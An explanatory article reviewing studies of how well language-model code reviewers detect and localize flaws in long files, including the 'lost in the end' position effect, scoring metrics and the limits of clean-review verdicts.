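# How reliably language models find flaws in long AI-written code files

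## What an AI code reviewer does and how its reliability is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads source code and looks for problems, usually before the code becomes part of a shared program. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. A developer submits work, and the team decides how urgently it needs review. A reviewer then gathers the background, reads the code and comments on unclear logic, likely bugs or breaches of the project's conventions, and the developer revises until the reviewer is satisfied. The median wait for a first review on one company's internal projects was often hours long, according to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026).

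Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of this reading, and other models wrote much of the code they read. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that one product, Copilot code review, accounts for more than one in five reviews on the code-hosting site. Here, an LLM reviewer is an LLM given the task of finding flaws in code, with or without tools. A flaw is any defect that a review should report, and a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. An LLM reviewer may do better at the start of a long file than towards its end, or the reverse, and a single score for the file would not show the difference.

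Most teams review changes rather than whole programs. According to GitHub's user guide *Pull requests*, a pull request is a proposal to merge code changes into a project, and reviewers read the changes as a diff. A diff shows the lines that a change adds and removes, with little of the surrounding code. Git, the version-control program GitHub runs on, prints three unchanged lines on either side of a change by default (*diff-context-options*, 2025). If a developer alters one line of a 2,000-line file, the reviewer therefore sees about eight lines. But when an AI system writes a file from scratch, every line is new, so the diff is as long as the file.

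### Three forms of AI review

The simplest way to review code with a language model is to paste a whole file into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and ask for the flaws. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) did this with 534 files from four open-source projects. A human reviewer had noted at least one security defect in each file. The median file had 815 lines and the average was 2,107. The basic prompt asked the model to describe each defect, give its line number and propose a fix, or to reply with a fixed sentence if it detected none. The study used single files because the full set of files in a change was usually too long for the models. Since the model receives the whole file and no other code, a flaw's position in the file is also its position in the input, which makes this setup the natural one for experiments on position.

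A second form supplies the diff with a little of the surrounding code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes the reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding system Codex, reports that most earlier attempts at automated review worked this way. This form is the fastest, but it often misses how a change interacts with the rest of the program. Designers try to compensate by adding more text to the prompt. The prompt in *LAURA* (2025), for example, includes a widened diff, the pull request description, the commit message, and similar past diffs with their review comments.

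The third form is an agent, a model that works in a loop and can call tools to open other files, search the repository (the project's full store of code) or run the program. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the repository and let it run code, and found that it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms (reports of flaws that are not there) than when it had only the diff. OpenAI was evaluating its own system, though it used human raters. GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) announced a similar change in March 2026. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes several agents that read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and a further step that checks their candidate findings against the code's behaviour. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

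Agents differ in how freely they can explore the code. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) assigns a sub-agent to each changed file and gives it six fixed tools instead of a general command line. To keep the model's input small, each tool has a limit on how much text it can return. The sub-agent works until it declares the task done or reaches a maximum number of rounds. An experimenter who pastes in a file knows exactly what the model received, but an agent's input depends on what it chooses to open. This makes reliability harder to measure, because an agent can miss a flaw simply by never opening the lines that contain it.

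### Tokens and the context window

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are short, common strings such as a word, a piece of a longer word, a bracket or a run of spaces. A language model processes these tokens rather than individual characters or lines. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, usually including its answer.

As a rule of thumb, a token is about four characters. If a line of code averages 40 characters, or ten tokens, a 2,000-line file is about 20,000 tokens. The true figure varies with the programming language, indentation and tokenizer, and could easily be 50% higher.

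The files that Yu and colleagues collected give a sense of what this means in practice. A file too long for a model's window produced no answer, so the number of answers under the basic prompt rises with the window:

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Roughly, in lines of code | Files answered, of 534 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,000 | 400 | 119 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 32,000 | 3,200 | 385 |
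| GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | 12,800 | 470 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 128,000 | 12,800 | 503 |

The last two models have windows of the same size but still differ by 33 files, so window size alone does not explain the difference. More importantly for interpreting such studies, the models' overall scores are based on different sets of files, and the longest files are missing for the models with the smallest windows. Yu and colleagues therefore also scored every model on the 57 files that all the models could process, which were among the shorter ones.

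A 2,000-line file fills less than a sixth of a 128,000-token context window, so a model with a window of that size can read the whole file without any text being cut off. If it misses a flaw, the flawed line was still in its input.

### Detection, localization and explanation

"Finding a flaw" can mean detecting whether a file or change has one, localizing it to the line at fault, or explaining what goes wrong there and why. Khan and colleagues, who surveyed 99 papers on code review, list flagging defective changes, localizing issues and writing review comments as separate tasks. A model can detect a flaw without localizing or explaining it, so a study's results depend greatly on which of these it scores.

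Yu and colleagues called a model's answer "instrumental" only if it named the same type of defect as the human reviewer, placed it within the right lines and described it usefully. An answer that was partly wrong but still pointed towards the defect was "helpful". With its best prompt, DeepSeek-R1 gave an instrumental answer 9.6% of the time and an instrumental or helpful one 12.3% of the time. Another 31.3% of its answers were useless, for instance because they said the code had no defects. The remaining 56% named some other defect, and the researchers could not tell whether it was real.

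Every file was flawed, so a study that asked only whether each one was flawed would have counted any answer that named a defect as correct, even if it named the wrong one. DeepSeek-R1 would have scored 69% on that measure. The May 2024 version of GPT-4, using the prompt that worked best for it, would have scored 59%, though 13% of its answers at least pointed to the defect and 5% were instrumental. The detection scores are nearly meaningless on their own because a program that replied "flawed" to everything would have scored 100%, so a yes-or-no test also needs to include sound files.

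These low scores may somewhat understate the models' performance, because some of the unconfirmed defects were probably real. But someone who has to repair the code needs to know which line is wrong and why.

In *OpenCodeReview*, the agent quotes the code it objects to, and separate software works out the line number. The quotation can be imprecise or incomplete, so the software has three stages, each a fallback for the one before. A comment on the wrong line can therefore mean that the model misread the code or that the software misplaced a correct finding.

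### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of the flaws present that the reviewer reports. Precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that are real flaws. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a 2,000-line file has 10 flaws and the reviewer makes 8 reports. Six of them are right, each about a different flaw, and two are false alarms. Recall is 6/10, or 0.6. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67.

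Suppose also that 4 of the 6 correct reports concern the first half of the file and 2 concern the second. Recall is then 4/5, or 0.8, in the first half and 2/5, or 0.4, in the second. The overall recall of 0.6 and the F1 score don't show this difference, because both would be the same if the reviewer had found three flaws in each half.

However, one file cannot show that the gap is real. If a reviewer were equally likely to find any of the ten flaws and found six, the split would be 4 to 2 or more uneven about half the time (in 110 of the 210 ways of picking six flaws from ten). A study needs many flaws at many positions to show a position effect, which is a change in recall caused by where a flaw appears in the input, all else equal.

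Recall and precision pull against each other. A reviewer that reports every suspicion will catch more flaws and raise more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues chose precision on purpose, on the grounds that developers bypass a noisy tool and that a tool nobody uses protects nothing. They wanted findings for which the following quantity is as large as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

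Where checking takes a lot of effort, or false alarms do lasting damage to trust, a reviewer tuned in this way will not report flaws it is only fairly sure of. Trębacz and colleagues could also change how the same model balanced missed flaws against false alarms by changing its instructions, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Recall therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, and low recall may partly reflect suspected flaws that the model did not report. For the automatic checks they use while training a code-writing model, they prefer a reviewer that reports more, because a missed mistake does more harm there than a false alarm.

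F1 weights recall and precision equally by convention, which may not suit a given purpose. Figures from products in use leave out recall. Trębacz and colleagues report that code authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. That rate is a fair but loose stand-in for precision, and it doesn't account for flaws the reviewer failed to comment on.

### Ground truth

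To measure recall, researchers compare the reviewer's reports with a list of the real flaws, called the ground truth. They get this list in one of three ways.

- Seeded flaws: researchers insert faults into code at places of their choosing, so they know what is wrong and where.
- Known vulnerabilities with their patches: researchers take a program as it stood before a security fix and use the lines that the fix changed to locate the flaw.
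- Past human review comments: researchers treat what human reviewers objected to at the time as the flaws to find, as Yu and colleagues did, starting from 614 such comments.

Some test sets combine these methods. *Sphinx* (2026) has a model write its own version of a change, then uses a model to compare that version with the code the project merged and turn the differences into review comments. All of these lists of known flaws have gaps. Trębacz and colleagues, for instance, say their test set contains only issues that people had already identified, so it cannot show whether a new finding is correct. Seeding has a clear advantage for studying how a flaw's position affects detection, because a researcher can put the same flaw at line 100 and then at line 1,900 without changing anything else.

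### What a verdict of "no flaws found" is worth

Reviewing tools often report nothing. When Anthropic's reviewer finds no issues, it notes this on the pull request. When a run fails or times out, the check's title shows this, but no findings appear. The check ends with a neutral result in both cases, which never blocks the merge. A team that checks only whether the merge is blocked will not notice that a review failed.

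Even a completed review that reports no defects may be weak evidence that the code has none. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, a late 2023 model, only files with a known defect. Under the basic prompt, 97% of its answers on Python files and 98% on C and C++ files were useless, meaning that they either reported no defects or failed to do the task. DeepSeek-R1 did much better in 2025, with 33% of its answers useless across all the files it could read. The companies acknowledge the problem. GitHub warns in its *Application card* for Copilot agents that they may miss problems, especially where changes are large or complex. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) nonetheless lifted the limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines on the pull requests that Copilot will review. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and caution teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

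How much a clean verdict is worth depends on the reviewer's recall, both overall and in each part of the file. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example has a true recall of 0.8 in the first half of a file and 0.4 in the second, and raises no false alarms. It reviews 1,000 files, of which 500 are sound, 250 have exactly one flaw in the first half, and 250 have exactly one in the second. It misses 50 of the early flaws and 150 of the late ones, so it clears 700 files, and 200 of those, or 29%, still have a flaw. The overall recall of 0.6 gives the same 29%, but it doesn't show that three quarters of the remaining flaws are in the second half. A person with time to reread only half of each cleared file would need the separate figures to know which half to choose.

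## The experiment that found late flaws are missed more often

The most direct evidence on position comes from *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025). The researchers placed the same vulnerability at different positions in files of several lengths and tested whether six language models from 2023 and 2024 could locate it. In the longer files, the models did worse the later the flaw appeared. The researchers called this pattern "lost in the end", after "lost in the middle", in which a model makes the worst use of material halfway through its input.

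The controlled test reused the prompt and matching rule from an earlier benchmark on real files, and some of the test's weaknesses come from that benchmark.

### The files and the question put to the models

The files come from the CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public list of known vulnerabilities with links to their fixes. Sovrano and colleagues took the entries from March 2018 to March 2024 and kept those whose fix changed exactly one source file. They labelled the version before the fix vulnerable and the version after it patched. They then dropped every type of vulnerability with fewer than 100 such files, because their statistical tests needed at least that many. This left 794 vulnerable files of three types, and the same 794 files in patched form:

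- cross-site scripting (543 files), where text from an attacker ends up in a web page and runs there as code
- SQL injection (146 files), where such text becomes part of a database command
- path traversal (105 files), where it gives the attacker access to files outside the folder that the program meant to expose.

Nearly two thirds of the files are PHP. The median length is between 6,000 and 9,000 characters depending on the type, or roughly 150 to 220 lines at 40 characters a line. That is short for AI-written code, though about a quarter of the files are longer than 15,000 characters.

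One flaw the models had to find was a path traversal in Icinga, a monitoring program. The program appended a user name from a form to a file path, so someone could enter a "name" that led to a different folder. The fix replaced the name with a scrambled version and tightened a check in another function about 70 lines earlier. A model would have got credit for naming a changed line in either place.

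The researchers gave each model one file at a time, named the type of vulnerability on record for that file, and asked whether any line might contain it. The model had to give a short explanation, copy the line at fault, and then answer YES or NO. The prompts for all three vulnerability types used the same worked example, a cross-site scripting flaw with the answer YES. This task is easier than ordinary review because the model is told which type of flaw to look for, but harder because it gets only one guess.

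The researchers ran the models without customization, as a developer might, but set the temperature (which controls how random the output is) to zero.

### Baseline scores

The table gives each model's recall on the real files and the share of the model's context window taken up by a 25,000-character file, the longest in the later controlled test.

| Model | Window (characters, approx.) | Share filled by 25,000 characters | Recall, path traversal | Recall, SQL injection | Recall, cross-site scripting |
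|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 120,000 | 21% | .352 | .322 | .183 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 250,000 | 10% | .476 | .432 | .236 |
| Llama 3 70B | 30,000 | 83% | .430 | .481 | .233 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 60,000 | 42% | .404 | .469 | .192 |
| GPT-4 turbo | 500,000 | 5% | .600 | .466 | .243 |
| GPT-4o | 500,000 | 5% | .571 | .514 | .309 |

Even the best model found fewer than a third of the cross-site scripting flaws, although this is by far the most common of the three types. Accuracy, the share of all files that a model judged correctly, was even worse, with a high of .324 for GPT-4 turbo on path traversal. Half of the files were patched, so a program that always answered NO would have scored .5.

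The published scores imply that GPT-4 turbo fell below that level mostly by flagging patched files as vulnerable. Its recall was .600 on 105 vulnerable path-traversal files, which is 63 hits. Its precision was .387, so it also raised about 100 false alarms. There were only 105 patched files, so it must have cleared about 5 of them, which matches the published accuracy: (63 + 5) / 210 = .324. GPT-4o's scores on cross-site scripting similarly imply that it raised false alarms on about 511 of 543 patched files.

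Some of these alarms may have been correct, because a patched file can still contain another flaw of the same type. The prompt probably also contributed to the alarms, because the model had to explain why a line might be at fault before answering whether one was, and the only example in the prompt ended in YES.

The calculation also helps resolve an inconsistency in how Sovrano and colleagues describe their scoring of wrong lines. They first say that a YES with the wrong line is a false positive, but in the next paragraph they say that on a vulnerable file it is a false negative, or miss. Recall is hits divided by the sum of hits and misses, so the first rule would leave wrong-line answers out of recall. The scores fit the second rule. GPT-4 turbo's 63 hits and 42 misses add up to 105, the total number of vulnerable files. Under the first rule, this would mean that it never gave a wrong line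 for a vulnerable file, which is implausible because the later error analysis consists of wrong lines.

In most of the benchmark's misses, the model therefore probably reported a flaw but named the wrong line. If GPT-4 turbo answered YES on vulnerable path-traversal files about as often as on patched ones, it did this in about 37 of its 42 misses. Such an answer would give a developer a reason to check the file but would point to the wrong place in it.

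### Real files could not separate position from size

Sovrano and colleagues first examined position by fitting logistic regressions to the models' answers on the 794 vulnerable files. A logistic regression estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here a hit, changes with another quantity. One set of regressions used the size of the file in characters, and the other used the number of characters before the flaw. The slopes were negative and statistically significant for each type of vulnerability, so the models were less likely to find a flaw when the file was larger or the flaw came later.

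These two findings could easily reflect the same effect. A flaw can't appear 20,000 characters into a 10,000-character file, so late flaws occur only in long files. If flaws in long files are harder to find for any reason, late flaws will seem harder to find too.

Recall would fall as files get longer even if the model used every part of the file equally well, because there are more lines to choose from. A reviewer who picks a line at random has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the flawed one in a file of 100 lines and a 1 in 1,000 chance in a file of 1,000.

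In principle, a regression that includes both file length and flaw position can separate their effects. The researchers fitted one and report that it agreed with the simpler regressions. But most of the files had fewer than 20,000 characters, and the flaws were often in the first 10,000, so there were few of the cases needed to distinguish the two effects, such as early and late flaws in equally long files. The researchers therefore built those cases themselves.

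### Moving the same flaw through the file

The second experiment, "code in the haystack", is named after a common test in which a model must find one planted sentence in a long text.

1. They chose five vulnerable files for each type, 15 in all, and found the main flawed line in each.
2. They cut out a block of code around that line. If the line belonged to a function of fewer than 500 characters, the block was the whole function. Otherwise they took a few lines on either side and rewrote them as a new function of about 500 characters.
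3. They placed the block at the very start of a file, then 500 characters further on, then another 500, until it reached the end.
4. They filled the space before and after the block with other functions from the same file, or from the same project when the original file was too short. Functions do not come in convenient lengths, so a packing algorithm chose the combination that came closest to the space available, with a tolerance of about 200 characters.

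The researchers did not use a language model for the rewriting or the filler, because a model under test might already be familiar with model-written code.

They did this for files of four sizes. The number of positions is the size divided by 500:

| File size (characters) | Positions | Files, with 5 vulnerabilities at each position |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8 | 40 |
| 8,000 | 16 | 80 |
| 16,000 | 32 | 160 |
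| 25,000 | 50 | 250 |
| Total | 106 | 530 |

That makes 530 files for each type and 1,590 in total. Each model read every file five times, because answers can vary a little between runs even at temperature zero.

The choice of five vulnerabilities came from a power analysis, which calculates how much data a test needs to detect an effect of a given size. Assuming that position had a medium to large effect, each regression needed at least 273 files. Llama 3's window of about 30,000 characters limited the file size. A file of that length has 60 positions where a vulnerability could be placed, so five vulnerabilities would give 300 files, enough to exceed the minimum.

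A correct location scored +1 and anything else scored −1. For each size, position, model and type, the researchers averaged the scores over the five vulnerabilities and then over the five runs. If a model found two of the five, its score for that run was (2 − 3) / 5 = −0.2. The confusion over false positives and false negatives does not affect this part of the study, because a wrong line scores −1 under either label.

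### What the controlled test found

Sovrano and colleagues plotted the scores as heatmaps for the three most accurate models, GPT-4 turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3. In the largest files, the models scored higher on flaws near the beginning than on those near the end. The researchers saw no recovery in scores towards the last positions, which a "lost in the middle" effect would have produced. The strength of the effect and the file size at which it began varied with the model and the type of flaw. For SQL injection, all three models had difficulty once the file was longer than 4,000 characters, or about 100 lines.

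Across all six models, the regressions again showed that detection declined significantly with both position and size. The decline was steeper for position, which the researchers took as a sign that position matters more.

The design does not fully separate file size from the block's position. The block starts on average 1,750 characters into the smallest files and 12,250 into the largest, and positions from 16,000 characters onward exist only in the largest. Across the 106 combinations of size and position, the correlation between them is about 0.55. The estimated effect of position in a regression on position alone will therefore include some of the effect of size.

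However, the effect of size can't fully explain the slope for position. If only size mattered, and its effect were roughly linear, the slope for position would be about 0.6 times as steep as the slope for size. Instead, it was steeper than the slope for size. So position does seem to have an effect in these data beyond the length effect (the change in recall or precision caused by how much text the reviewer is given).

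In larger files, the models' incorrect guesses also clustered near the start. In files of 16,000 and 25,000 characters, most of these guesses fell within the first 6,000 characters, which is 24% of the text in the largest files. In files of 4,000 and 8,000 characters, they were spread roughly evenly. The flaws were evenly distributed by design, so unbiased guesses would not have clustered this way. The researchers suspect that the models learned this bias from their training data.

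A large context window does not prevent models from missing late flaws more often. The effect appeared in GPT-4 turbo, although a file of 25,000 characters takes up about 5% of its window. The paper refers to files that approach the limits of the context window. A nearly full window could explain the effect in Llama 3, whose window was 83% full with the largest files, but not in the two GPT-4 models.

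The experiment only tested files of up to 25,000 characters, or about 625 lines at 40 characters a line. A 2,000-line file would have about 80,000 characters, more than three times as many as the longest file tested. The experiment doesn't show whether recall at the end of such a file would be lower still or whether the decline would level off.

### Fifteen vulnerabilities, many times over

Sovrano and colleagues published the study in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Software Engineering*. Its controlled test provides better evidence than correlations in real files, but there are several reasons to be careful about drawing conclusions from it.

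The regressions treat the 530 results for each type as independent, but they come from five vulnerabilities, each tested 106 times. This does not bias the comparison between positions, because every vulnerability appears at every position, so a hard one lowers the score at the start as much as at the end.

The result may not generalize to other cross-site scripting flaws. Position may matter a great deal for one flaw and hardly at all for another, and five examples are too few to show how common each case is. The significance levels don't account for this uncertainty, so they overstate the confidence we should have about cross-site scripting in general.

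The heatmaps average over the five vulnerabilities of each type, so they don't show whether detection declined for all five or whether two of them produced most of the slope. Separate results for each vulnerability would allow a cruder test that counts vulnerabilities instead of files. If position made no difference, detection of each vulnerability would be as likely to rise as to decline. All five of one type would then decline by luck about once in 32 tries, and all 15 about once in 33,000. A decline that consistent would be strong evidence, even from a small sample.

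The analysis of real files covered 794 different vulnerabilities but could not separate the effect of position from that of size. The controlled test mostly separated them but had only 15 vulnerabilities. Because the two have different weaknesses and their results agree in direction, together they are better evidence than either alone.

The controlled test does not quite hold all potential confounding factors constant, though Sovrano and colleagues write that it does. Each time the block moves, the packing algorithm refills the space around it, so the neighbouring code changes too. A function may also land far from code it depends on, or above an import statement that should precede it. These changes probably add noise, but it is hard to see why they would lower recall steadily towards the end of the file, so the objection seems minor.

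### One answer per file

The prompt is a more serious problem because it allows the model to report only one line, so the model has reason to stop at the first line that looks wrong. When the real flaw comes later in the file, more code precedes it, and the model has more chances to find something else suspicious first. Some of those other lines may also be real flaws, since the filler came from projects with a known vulnerability of the same type, but the scoring would still count them as errors.

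A small calculation shows how much this could explain. A hypothetical reviewer reads every part of a file equally well, always recognizes the real flaw when it gets there, and reports the first suspicious line it meets. If each 500-character block of filler has a 5% chance of containing such a line, the reviewer has a 70% chance (0.95⁷) of reaching a flaw in the last block of a 4,000-character file, because seven blocks come before it. In a 25,000-character file, 49 blocks come before the last one, and the chance falls to 8% (0.95⁴⁹). If flaws were spread evenly through the longer files, about 64% of the reviewer's wrong answers in those files would fall within the first 6,000 characters.

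This imaginary reviewer has no difficulty with late text, yet its results look much like those of the experiment. The 5% figure is a reasonable assumption, given that GPT-4 turbo named a suspicious line in about 95% of the patched path-traversal files. The match is imperfect because the reviewer would put half of its wrong answers in the first quarter of a 4,000-character file, whereas the real models spread theirs fairly evenly. A reviewer that sometimes overlooked the real flaw would match the experiment more closely.

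The experiment doesn't show whether the models miss late flaws because they handle late code poorly or because they settle too early on a line that looks wrong. If they settle too early, asking for every flaw in the file would recover many of the late ones, but it would recover few if they handle late code poorly.

Two other studies offer evidence on this, but their results differ. In *Order Matters!*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 a failing test and a list of the functions it ran, and asked them to rank the ten most suspicious. GPT-4o mini ranked a faulty function first in 57% of the Java cases when the faulty functions were at the start of the list, and in 19% when the list was reversed.

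GPT-4o mini's top ten included a faulty function in 86% of cases when the faulty functions came first in the input, and in 35% when they came last. Allowing ten answers should have closed most of the gap seen with single answers if late functions were missed only for lack of room. This suggests that the one-line prompt did not produce the whole effect, although ten answers is still a limit and the models were ranking functions, not reviewing a file.

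Lee, Sharma and Hu (2024) found contrary evidence in *Bug In the Code Stack*. They tested 11 models, including the same GPT-3.5 turbo, GPT-4 turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They planted one syntax error, such as a missing colon, at one of five depths in Python code of up to 16,000 tokens, and asked the models for its line number and type. This prompt also allowed only one answer, and the longest inputs were more than twice as long as those in Zurich. Yet many of the models did worst near the centre and better at both the top and the bottom.

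Lee and colleagues had removed code with existing syntax errors from the filler, so a model reading from the top would have found nothing else to report before it reached the planted error. Their result is what we would expect if the early-stopping explanation were right, but it doesn't prove that explanation. A model can spot a missing colon by reading the line it belongs on, but to find an injection flaw it has to follow data from one part of the file to another. It might still be able to spot syntax errors late in a file but not injection flaws.

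Repeating the controlled test with a prompt that asks for every flaw would separate the two explanations fairly well. The study shows that these models are less likely to name a late flaw when they are allowed to name only one line. It is plausible that they are worse at analysing late code, but the study does not establish this.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The newest of the six models is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and none of them works through a long chain of reasoning before answering, as some later models do. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the controlled test on models from 2025 or 2026, though a small or recent one could easily be missed.

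The closest substitute is *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, a 2025 study by Haroon, Khan and colleagues. They planted simple one-line faults, such as a swapped operator or a loop that ends one step early, in each quarter of Python and Java programs. They then gave ten models the program and a description of what it should do, and asked for the faulty line. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, and older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

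Of the faults that the models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last. An even spread would put 25% in each. Accuracy was also lowest in the last quarter for all four kinds of fault. The programs averaged about 250 lines, so the decline appeared in programs shorter than many AI-written files.

This experiment is larger and more recent than the Zurich test, but it is not a replication. Haroon and colleagues report the position result for all ten models together, so the strength of the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone is unknown. That model was clearly better than most of the others overall. On Python programs it located 32% to 59% of the faults, depending on their kind, while Llama 3.1 located 9% to 16%. Its advantage could extend to the end of a file or lie mostly near the start. The prompt again asked for a single line, so the doubt about early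 stopping also applies here, although a description of the program's purpose should make it easier to dismiss a harmless line that looks odd.

Newer models can still show position effects. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that MiMo-v2-Flash solved at least 96% of reasoning problems placed at the end of its longest inputs, but 8% of the same kind placed in the middle, when other solved problems surrounded them. This result can't substitute for a test on code, because the task is different and the model did well at the end of the input, where the experiment found that flaws were missed more often.

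A direct test would be inexpensive. The original experiment's five runs cost a little over $400, and the data and scripts are public.

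## Start, middle or end: why studies disagree about position

In some other experiments with long code, models did worst in the middle of the input, while others found no weak spot. The experiments used different models, tasks and input lengths, but most of the disagreement seems to come from the tasks.

### Lost in the middle

In 2023, Greg Kamradt published the planted-sentence test that "code in the haystack" is based on. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported that models did worse on natural-language tasks when the relevant information was in the middle of the input. Newer models retrieve planted text almost perfectly, so researchers have turned to tasks where the model has to draw conclusions from what it reads.

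Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this for code in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They distinguish lexical recall, the ability to reproduce code from the input word for word, from semantic recall, the ability to use what the code does. To measure semantic recall, they built SemTrace, a task in which the model gets a short Python function that takes a number x and fills a list with four to ten results, each x plus or minus an arbitrary number. For x = 81, the expressions x − 43, x + 88, x − 65 and x − 74 give 38, 169, 16 and 7. Experience with other programs doesn't help a model predict the list, and the chance of guessing even a four-item list is one in 1.6 billion. For comparison, they used CRUXEval, a set of 800 simple Python functions where a model has to predict the output from the input, or the reverse.

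In the preprint of *Sense and Sensitivity*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) put each function at one of 11 evenly spaced positions among 20, 40, 60 or 80 unrelated functions. These averaged about 200 tokens each, so the longest inputs had about 16,000 tokens, or 1,600 lines. The ten models included GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder. None was a reasoning model, one that works through a long chain of steps before it answers.

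In the published version, accuracy fell by a median of 92.73% on SemTrace and 53.36% on CRUXEval as the function approached the middle. The preprint gives such drops as percentages of a model's accuracy at its best position. If the published figures work the same way, a model that solved 60% of the SemTrace problems at its best position would solve about 4% near the middle.

SemTrace's scoring magnifies the drop because it counts a list as correct only if every item is right. Suppose a list has seven items and the model's errors on them are independent. If accuracy on each item falls from 98% to 67%, the share of fully correct lists falls from 87% to 6%, a relative drop of 93%. Losing a third of the lines is still a large effect. Some errors also came from unfinished arithmetic rather than failed recall. As the function approached the centre, several models more often found the right line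 but wrote "81 − 43" instead of 38.

"Middle" is also imprecise. On CRUXEval, accuracy fell over most of the input, was lowest 60% to 80% of the way through, and recovered only near the end. Before that recovery, the curve looks much like "lost in the end", so the results differ from those of the controlled position test mainly in roughly the last fifth of the input.

GPT-4.1, the newest of the ten models, lost at most 15 percentage points on CRUXEval and almost nothing on the basic version of SemTrace. Štorek and colleagues suspected that it had memorized two-digit sums, so they gave it longer numbers. Its accuracy then dropped by up to 31 points on four-digit sums. To save money, they tested this model on only 100 problems per position. The best and worst of 11 such scores would differ by several points by chance alone, so these maximum losses are probably a little too high.

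### One syntax error in clean code

The evidence is weaker for the dip near the centre that Lee and colleagues found when they tested models available in 2024 on syntax errors. They show the dip in a heat map and describe it in one sentence, but they don't report a number for each of the five evenly spaced depths or a significance test.

They report five trials for each combination of depth and length, but the percentages in their results don't fit that number. They also chose the type of error at random, and some types were much harder to find than others. GPT-4o found 93% of missing colons but 18% of missing quotation marks. A depth that happened to get several missing quotation marks would look like a blind spot.

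The experiment is more informative about how well a good model can perform late in the input. At 16,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 74%, averaged over the five depths. Even if it scored 100% at the two depths nearest the start, it must have averaged at least 57% over the other three. In the controlled position test, the same model did worse on late vulnerabilities in files less than half as long. GPT-4o can evidently read late code well enough to spot an obvious fault there, so an inability to read that far doesn't explain the decline in the controlled test.

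### No effect within a single function

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran new experiments for their literature survey, *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), and found no position effect. They used C, C++ and Java functions from MegaVul, a collection of known vulnerabilities, in four length groups from under 30 lines to 90 or more. Judging by their sampling rules, they used about 1,200 vulnerable functions and as many non-vulnerable ones. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4 and three reasoning models (Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3).

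The researchers left each flaw where it was and measured its position by the lines that the real fix had changed, as a fraction of the function's length. When they plotted recall against position, they found no pattern, whether they used the first changed line, the last or the average. The result was the same when they included only fixes whose changed lines were close together. They concluded that the models analyse code uniformly.

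The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the models only had to classify each function as vulnerable or not. A model that flagged a function because of a harmless line at the top got full credit for a flaw at the bottom, and these models seem to have flagged functions readily. Their average recall on C functions ranged from 0.79 to 0.91 across categories of flaw. With the same prompt on a different set of functions, half of them vulnerable, their weighted F1 was 0.61 to 0.66 (here, the average of the F1 scores for vulnerable and sound functions). A model with a recall of 0.85 would score about 0.64 if it also flagged 55% of the sound functions.

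If the false-alarm rate on MegaVul was similar, the models may have gotten many answers right for the wrong reason, and the flaw's position would not affect those answers. The null result is fairly good evidence that position has little effect on a yes-or-no verdict about a short function, but it provides little evidence about localization and none about long files.

### Which differences matter

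| Study | Newest models | Longest input | What the model had to do | Weakest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovrano and colleagues | 2024 | about 6,000 tokens | name one line with a given type of vulnerability | end |
| Haroon and colleagues | 2025 | about 250 lines on average | name one faulty line, given the program's purpose | last quarter |
| Lee and colleagues | 2024 | 16,000 tokens | name the only syntax error | near the centre, for many models |
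| Štorek and colleagues | 2025 | about 16,000 tokens | work out what one given function does | 60% to 80% of the way through |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | single functions, some over 90 lines | say whether the function is vulnerable | none found |

Input length can help explain the null result. At least three quarters of the functions that Wu and colleagues used were shorter than the shortest files in the controlled test, and the models' wrong guesses in those shortest files were also spread fairly evenly. But length can't explain why accuracy recovers at the end in some experiments and not in others. The longest files in the controlled test are between the 20-function and 40-function inputs of Štorek and colleagues in length, yet accuracy still varies with position differently in the two studies.

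The kind of search may be a better explanation. A model asked what one function returns can ignore the other 80 once it has found the right one, but a model looking for an unspecified flaw has to judge every line, and any line can mislead it. In both experiments where accuracy was lowest at the end, the model had to find a flaw among other lines that could look suspicious. Where accuracy recovered at the end, either the question identified the target or the surrounding code had no similar errors. This explanation fits all four localization and tracing experiments, but the studies are so few and differ in so many ways that the fit could be a coincidence.

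Limiting a model to one answer is not enough to cause the "lost in the end" effect, because Lee's models had the same limit and did not show it. The limit probably causes the effect only when there are also decoys, lines that look wrong and that the model reports instead of the real flaw.

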